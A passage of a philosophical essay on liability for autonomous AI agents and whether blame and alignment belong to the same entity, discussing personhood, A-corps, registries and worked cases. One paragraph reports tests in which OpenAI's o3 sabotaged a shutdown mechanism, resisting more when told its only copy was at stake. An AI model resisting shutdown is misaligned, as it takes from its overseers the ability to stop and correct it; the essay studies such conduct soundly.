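In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician Adam Schiavi calls AI personhood "responsibility laundering" because it would let people blame the agent for what they set in motion. He proposes that a named person authorise what each agent may do, keep the power to stop it, and answer for it even when it exceeds its authority. His worry is realistic, since Air Canada tried in its defence to treat its chatbot as a separate entity without any law to support this.

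Leibo and colleagues reply that requiring a human sponsor won't be enough, because sponsors die or disappear, and those who remain can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The argument about control and foresight is weak, because lawmakers can make owners strictly liable. The loss of sponsors is a better reason, but it supports personhood only for agents without a traceable owner.

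Much therefore depends on how the law treats an owner who can be found. Leibo and colleagues mention the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master could give a slave to trade with and that capped what the master owed. They propose that AI agents carry capital or insurance in a similar way. If the warehouse agents had a fund of €5,000 and the neighbours could claim nothing beyond it, the firm would avoid up to €10,000 of the bill, which is what Schiavi fears. If the fund is only the first source of payment and the firm owes the rest, personhood doesn't shield the firm. When an agent has no owner, even a capped fund gives victims something to claim.

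An AI agent may also be harder to arrest than a ship, because it could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest traders close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should have to register before they can do business, and that the companies providing the underlying models should check the register. But a registrar that can keep agents from doing business could also refuse any agent without an insured owner. Personhood would then matter mainly for agents whose owners disappear after registration.

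A lawsuit may be of little use against a dangerous, unregistered agent. Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, whose work Farrar describes, compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Owners were responsible for their dogs, including dangerous ones, and people tolerated foxes. Wolves were dangerous and had no owners, so people hunted them down. An ownerless agent that attacks computers is more like a wolf, and the urgent task is to stop it.

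### What liability can do about a gap in blame

A lawsuit can reveal that someone was responsible where there seemed to be a responsibility gap. If Rosa's lawyers get the firm's records, they may find that a manager read an alert about the agents and ignored it. A quick settlement would pay her sooner, but the manager's role might never be discovered. A public judgment can also prevent the next firm from claiming that nobody could have known about the risk.

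Liability can also give someone a reason to treat prevention as their job. A firm that expects to pay for accidents is more likely to appoint a safety lead, which would help with what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the active responsibility gap.

Like List's proposal to transfer liability, an order to pay can't make people blameworthy if they took reasonable care. But paying doesn't remove blame either. Suppose the drain-cleaner firm expects to pay €950 a year for harm to its neighbours and keeps the agents because they save it €1,000. It might compensate Rosa promptly and in full for her wrist, and she could still fairly blame it for knowingly putting her at risk to save money.

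## Whether responsibility and alignment must be judged of the same entity

A court can decide who pays for Rosa's broken wrist without deciding what was wrong with the AI agents that cut off her power. Engineers might find that those agents were misaligned, since they did something that neither the firm nor the developer wanted. It is tempting to infer that the agents are therefore the ones to blame. That inference relies on what one could call the *shared-bearer claim*, which has two parts:

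- The same things are open to both judgments. Whatever can be aligned or misaligned can also be morally responsible, and the reverse.
- The two verdicts go together. The entity to blame for a harm is the one whose misalignment led to it.

The claim in this form is a reconstruction, but there is published support for parts of it.

### Why one bearer seems right

Judgments of responsibility and of alignment both seem to need an agent. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that we can ask at most how someone designed a car, whereas we can ask whether an AI system could be kind or compassionate, because AI systems have more of the properties of agents than other technologies do. Blame also applies only to agents. But the paper makes its point without claiming that AI systems are morally responsible, and the two judgments may need different kinds of agent, so an entity might qualify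 for one judgment but not the other.

Judgments of responsibility and alignment should also tell us what to correct. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. So the law can deter AI agents only if it groups them by their goals. Many copies of one model may share a goal or compete with one another.

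Arbel and colleagues make the same point about alignment. If developers align one entity and another does the harm, the harm continues. When Anthropic aligns Claude, for example, it is unclear whether "Claude" means the base model, each fine-tuned version or each conversation. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models treat their copies as part of what they are trying to preserve, though a change of wording can affect a model for other reasons.

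This is the best published support for judging responsibility and alignment of the same entity, but it concerns legal penalties, and the step from penalties to blame is a reconstruction. Penalties can work on any agent that responds to incentives, but blame requires more. Arbel and colleagues mention that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins, yet nobody blames them.

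Arbel and colleagues also do not think that the unit with the goals and the unit that pays already coincide. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its AI agents need. The agents in charge would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect, each surviving A-corp would act on one coherent set of goals, and the threat of damages would influence it as a whole. Nobody has tried this, and even if it worked, lawmakers would have created the entity to which both judgments apply. That is a reason to doubt that responsibility and alignment must always be judged of the same entity.

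One accident can also call for two corrections. If a car's brakes fail because a garage skipped an inspection, a mechanic repairs the brakes and we blame the garage. Similarly, besides grouping AI agents by their goals, Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace every AI action to a person, so that it can hold people accountable when they could have prevented the harm.

### The plea that the model was misaligned

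If responsibility and alignment can be judged of different entities, a firm might say that its model was misaligned and that nobody at the firm did anything wrong. This seems a good reason to judge both of the same entity, though the firm's defense can be understood in two ways.

The firm may mean that it isn't to blame because the model is. That version relies on the shared-bearer claim, because it infers blame from misalignment. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they wrongly treat some entity as a moral agent. It adds that design decisions that make this mistake more likely are moral acts. For instance, the drain-cleaner firm could give its purchasing agent a human name and have it apologise to the people with burned hands, who might then direct their anger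 at the software. Judging alignment and responsibility separately blocks this version of the plea, because even if the model were to blame, the firm could be to blame as well.

Alternatively, the firm may mean that it could not have known about the misalignment. Whether this ordinary excuse succeeds depends on what the firm knew and tested. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to judge it strictly. The paper argues that full alignment is impossible, so some misalignment will always remain. It compares AI developers to playground builders, who cannot stop children from falling but can limit the height and soften the ground. On this account, the remaining risk is acceptable only if developers have limited it, can justify it and keep their assessment open to revision. Justifying it means looking at who bears the risk, who had the power to accept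 it and who can get redress. A firm that says "our model was misaligned" is citing a risk that it should already have justified to the people exposed to it.

### Responsibility as a property of the whole system

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to making it true by definition that responsibility and alignment must be judged of the same entity. It defines the responsibility of a multi-agent AI system as "a lifecycle-wide capacity to maintain continuous agreement with human values" while the system achieves its goals, supported by measures that people can verify. "Agreement" here means alignment plus coordination, so that the agents also understand one another and act coherently.

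Hu and colleagues' example of poor agreement is an alert telling self-driving cars to "slow down due to road conditions". Suppose one car brakes hard, the car behind slows only a little, and they collide. Each car followed its own interpretation of the alert. An inspector who tested each car alone would find nothing wrong, so Hu and colleagues are right that the system as a whole needs its own assessment. Shen and colleagues' experiment with teams of AI agents supports the same conclusion.

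However, Hu and colleagues use "responsibility gap" to describe missing safeguards rather than moral responsibility, whereas Matthias uses it for harm that nobody can be blamed for. They rated ten kinds of multi-agent application, from software development to financial trading. They rated none as having any protection against attacks and seven as taking no account of uncertainty. If a manager removed the safeguards from a trading system to save money, there would be a gap in Hu and colleagues' sense, but the manager would obviously be to blame. A system with every safeguard might still do harm that nobody could have foreseen, which would be a gap only in Matthias's sense.

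Their definition also reverses the usual link between responsibility and blame. Under it, a system that loses touch with human values becomes less responsible. A driver who stops caring about other people also becomes irresponsible, but that makes her more open to blame for what she does. Hu and colleagues seem to mean "responsible" as in "responsible driving", which describes good conduct rather than who is at fault for bad conduct.

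A more charitable reading treats their proposal as one about duties. They give people a role at each stage. Regulators set limits during design, experts build in safeguards, evaluators check the system when it goes into use, and monitors watch it afterwards. They also describe the result as a single "socio-technical" system that includes people. If the people and AI agents shared a procedure for making decisions, the whole might be a group agent like a firm, and could then be judged for both responsibility and alignment. Whether it could be blamed would depend on how it made decisions and whether it could grasp moral reasons, not on its score for agreement. Two cars from rival makers have no such procedure, so the whole they form can't be to blame, even if it lacks agreement.

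### What each judgment requires

To judge alignment, we need a target and some behaviour or goals to compare with it. Van Lier and colleagues write about misaligned robots but explicitly do not claim that autonomous systems are agents. Floridi and Sanders (2004) draw an older version of this separation in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it. On their view, something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

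Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" more broadly than usual, which has odd results. If the threshold is "buy only approved ingredients", a purchasing agent that gets 999 orders right and one wrong counts as evil. It is more natural to say that one order in a thousand departed from the target. Brey (2014) argues that we can study the ethics of artifacts without treating them as moral agents, which avoids the strange vocabulary but keeps the useful part of Floridi and Sanders's idea.

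Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the same distinction for language models. Any system whose output can be correct or incorrect is open to what he calls thin normative evaluation. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person would. To be morally responsible, an agent must also be able to commit itself to an action and treat it as its own. Keshet thinks this requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, not just to people who read its output, and he denies that language models have such thoughts. They calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is and select one, often with some randomness, and he argues that random selection doesn't count as choosing.

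Keshet's conclusion about language models is open to dispute. List would say that describing how a model produces text doesn't settle whether it also has goals and options at a higher level of description. But the distinction between the two sorts of evaluation doesn't depend on who is right, and it supports the following argument against the first part of the shared-bearer claim.

| Step | Where it comes from |
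|---|---|
| A system is misaligned if its behaviour or goals depart from a target | A common definition, which van Lier and colleagues use for behaviour without assuming an agent |
| A system can depart from a target without moral competence | Implied by Keshet's thin evaluation |
| Blame requires moral competence | A common view, which Scanlon and others reject |
| So a system can be misaligned without being open to blame | Reconstruction |

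Someone who agrees with Scanlon about cruel people can reject the third step. That would not be enough to defend the shared-bearer claim, because cruelty involves an attitude towards the people harmed, and a thermometer has no attitudes. We would still need to show that a misaligned system has some attitude towards the people it harms.

Even moral competence may not be enough for responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to identify moral considerations and make suitable judgments from the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's conduct. A model might give excellent advice about a leaking bottle and still not act for moral reasons when it orders bottles. The paper also describes failures that suggest current models lack robust moral competence, even though their answers can be persuasive.

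A fair chance to do otherwise matters to blame but not to alignment. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, no program could meet both the safety goal and the budget. A program that missed the budget was misaligned with its instructions, even though it could not have met both goals. We could blame a person given the same instructions for choosing badly between the goals, but not for failing to meet both. This contrast is a reconstruction, but it follows from the purposes of the two judgments. Engineers want to know how far a result is from the target even when the target is out of reach, but it is unfair to blame someone for not doing the impossible.

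### A disposition and an act

Alignment usually concerns how a system tends to behave, while blame concerns something that someone has done. A misaligned model that never runs has harmed nobody, so there is nothing to blame it for. A careful driver who drives drunk once and hits a cyclist is to blame, even if it was out of character. We sometimes blame people for their character too, but a question about blame for one accident is normally about an act.

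The difference also explains why we can't infer misalignment from a bad result. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. At the time, the invention would have looked like what the system's users wanted. If transformers later did great harm, anyone who judged by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann compares this with hindsight in negligence law, where fault depends on what a person could have known when they acted.

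The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that alignment and blame must be judged of the same entity. Judging alignment requires fixing the target in advance, while judging blame requires asking what a particular person or firm could have known in advance. Großmann's protein example shows how one judgment can change without the other. An AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same kind of binding, so the same help could now be dangerous. Suppose the company learns this in March and leaves the system's instructions unchanged. In April, the system is the same and fits its instructions as well as before, but the judgment of blame has changed because the company no longer has an excuse that it had in February.

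### Five cases

The cases in the table are reconstructions, though the team and the pricing programs resemble real experiments. The AI systems are assumed to have no moral competence, and the firm is assumed to be a moral agent.

| Case | Alignment verdict | Who may be to blame? | Same bearer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchasing agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | The agent is misaligned with its developer's specification | A director who put it to work without checks | No |
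| A team breaches a standard that each member meets alone | The team is misaligned with the standard | An operator who never tested it as a team | No |
| An AI tool writes convincing letters for a fraudster | The tool is aligned with its user's intentions | The fraudster | No |
| Two pricing programs each maximise their owner's profit, and prices stay high | Each program is aligned with its owner's aim, but the pair is misaligned with competitive pricing | Perhaps nobody | No |
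| A firm keeps selling bottles that it knows will leak | The firm is misaligned with its published safety policy | The firm | Yes |

The purchasing agent and the team count against the first part of the claim, because only one of the two judgments applies to each. The fraudster's tool counts against the second part, and is the example that depends least on theories about AI. If the tool were a moral agent and knew about the fraud, it would be to blame as an accomplice but still be aligned with its user.

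A defender might answer that the fraudster is the misaligned one, because fraud is immoral. But if honesty is the target, the tool is misaligned too, because its letters are false, even though only the fraudster is to blame.

The defender could also treat the fraudster and the tool as one entity that is both misaligned and to blame, and do the same with the purchasing agent and the careless director, or the team and its operator. But we would have to know who is to blame before we could decide what to combine, so the defender's claim would not help us find out. It would also be impossible to refute. Großmann warns against a similar move, choosing an alignment target after seeing the harm.

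A firm can be judged for both alignment and responsibility, but one judgment does not settle the other. Suppose a firm causes harm by violating its published safety policy to satisfy its owners' wish for quick profits. It is misaligned with the policy and perfectly aligned with the owners' wish, but it is equally to blame whichever target is used. Those who deny that firms can be moral agents would not accept that the firm is the one responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that only humans should count as moral agents if the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve society. On that view, the firm would be misaligned with its policy, but its directors would be to blame.

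The pricing case is the least certain, because nobody gave the pair of programs a target. The public and the regulator want competitive pricing, but neither owner asked for it. If only a developer's or user's wishes count as targets, the pair is neither aligned nor misaligned. The harm would then involve no misalignment anywhere, and perhaps nobody would be to blame, so the case would not support the shared-bearer claim either.

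### Links that may survive

Even if responsibility and alignment don't have to be judged of the same entity, the two judgments may be connected in weaker ways. One possible connection, which is a reconstruction, is that every moral agent can be judged aligned or misaligned, though not everything that can be judged this way is a moral agent. This is probably true, since a moral agent has goals and acts on them, and we can compare those goals and acts with any target. But it doesn't tell us much, because we can make the same comparison for a thermostat.

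The link also gives no reason to expect the verdicts to agree. Suppose the drain-cleaner firm orders an engineer to falsify a pressure test and she refuses. She is misaligned with her employer's instructions but deserves praise. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if there are objective moral truths and a future AI system is a genuine moral agent, the system will align with those truths whether or not its designers want it to. That prediction seems too confident, since people are moral agents and often ignore what they know to be right, and the paper itself holds that blame makes sense only for those who can break moral rules. Still, the paper shows that being a better moral agent could make a system less aligned with its developer.

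Misalignment may also be *evidence* that somebody was negligent. How strong that evidence is depends on how often careful developers end up with the same problem. Suppose 10 out of 100 developers are careless, and the same misbehaviour appears in the models of 6 careless developers and 18 careful ones. Of the 24 developers with such a model, 6 are careless, so finding the misbehaviour raises the chance that a developer was careless from 10% to 25%. That is a reason to investigate the developer, but not enough to find it negligent.

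Now suppose we count any departure from the target, however small, and find one in the models of all 10 careless developers and 85 of the 90 careful ones. Finding a departure raises the chance that the developer was careless only from 10% to about 10.5%. If van Lier and colleagues are right that some misalignment will always remain, this case is closer to the usual one. Arbel and colleagues also accept that AI agents can develop bad goals despite their makers' best efforts. They compare training a model to training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. So only misalignment that a reasonable test would have caught is good evidence against the developer. The numbers are invented, but they show why a general finding that "the model was misaligned" should count for little in a dispute about fault.

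The most useful of these links is a duty to answer. Perhaps every AI system in use must have a person or organisation able to explain what it does, justify its risks and put things right. Several writers defend parts of this duty. Großmann wants those who deploy AI agents or give them resources to remain identifiable and accountable. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. The duty has the advantage of covering aligned systems as well as misaligned ones, since both can do harm.

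A deployer can have a duty to answer without being to blame. It is to blame only if it neglects a duty, such as the duty to close a control gap, without an excuse. On this view, the system is judged aligned or misaligned, the deployer has the duty, and whether anyone is to blame depends on how the deployer behaved.

The duty has a limit in cases like the two shops, where each owner can answer for one program but nobody deployed the pattern that keeps prices high. Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* discusses how to allocate moral responsibility across networks of people, programs and mixed groups, and its title suggests one answer, which is to assign responsibility without fault. For the shops, that might mean both owners must help end the pattern even though neither did wrong. This seems reasonable as a duty to put things right, but not as a reason to resent the owners.

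### If alignment is about goals

So far, we have assessed alignment by behaviour alone. Fewer things can be assessed for alignment if the assessment is about a system's goals, and fewer still if alignment also requires responding to moral reasons. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that behaving as instructed may not amount to robust alignment. It distinguishes real moral capacity from imitation by using the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza describe. A system with that control would recognise what matters morally in a situation, respond to it, respond differently if the reasons were different, and keep coherent values across many settings. If we required this control for any verdict of alignment, which goes further than the paper does, the five cases would look like this.

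| Can it be aligned or misaligned? | If alignment is about behaviour | If it is about goals | If it requires responding to moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| The team | Yes | Only if it has goals as a group | No |
| The fraudster's tool | Yes | Only if it has goals of its own | No |
| The pair of pricing programs | Yes | No, though each program alone may | No |
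| The firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If alignment is defined in terms of goals, judging alignment requires an agent, as judging responsibility does. But the purchasing agent can be judged for alignment, because it has a goal, and still not be blamed, because it lacks the moral competence that blame requires.

Under the strictest definition of alignment, only something close to a moral agent could be aligned or misaligned, which makes the first part of the shared-bearer claim nearly true. But the agent that ran to the coin's usual spot would then be neither aligned nor misaligned, and engineers would need a new word for what went wrong with it. The second part of the claim would still be false, because a firm could be to blame for using a morally capable AI agent to do something harmful that the agent had good reason to think was safe.

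Moral agency could also help produce alignment without being part of what alignment is. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that systems that pursue goals well but lack the capacity for moral responsibility are riskier, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own. This causal claim needs evidence from actual systems. It also concerns moral behaviour, which may not be what the developer wants, as the engineer's refusal shows.

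### Degrees and types of agency

Agency may come in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe it by a system's autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. They rate AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, at level 2 for goal complexity and level 1 for range. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, an older chatbot, at level 3 for both. A Waymo self-driving car gets level 4 for goal complexity because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules at the same time.

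These profiles help with alignment, since a system with complex goals can depart from its target in more ways. They matter less to blame, because none of the four measures assesses moral competence. Unlike AlphaGo, a Waymo car can irreversibly harm passengers and other road users, which is a reason to expect more care from Waymo but not to resent the car.

Moral competence may also come in degrees, in which case a system might be partly open to blame, much as an older child is. But its degree of blame would still not match its degree of misalignment. An agent that understood the danger could be fully to blame for a small departure from a safety rule, while one that understood nothing could be blameless for a huge departure. As AI agents gain moral competence, more of them may become open to both judgments, which would make the first part of the shared-bearer claim more plausible. It would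 not make the second part more plausible, as the case of the engineer who refuses to falsify a test shows. She is a full moral agent, and so, on List's view, may be the firm that ordered her to do it, yet she is the one who departs from instructions and the firm is the one to blame.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three of them conventional, including the legal agency of companies, and three contested, including the moral agency of companies. He calls the other two, the moral and the legal agency of individual non-humans, controversial. He thinks it unlikely that any AI technology is a moral agent, but argues that the law might one day let some AI systems create rights and duties by their actions.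 He wants this to supplement, not replace, the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

Legal agency therefore adds a third judgment, which can apply to a different entity from the other two. Suppose the warehouse agents belonged to an A-corp, and its directors in the drain-cleaner firm had ignored a warning about the neighbours' power controls. The agents would be misaligned, the A-corp would owe Rosa money, and the directors would be to blame.
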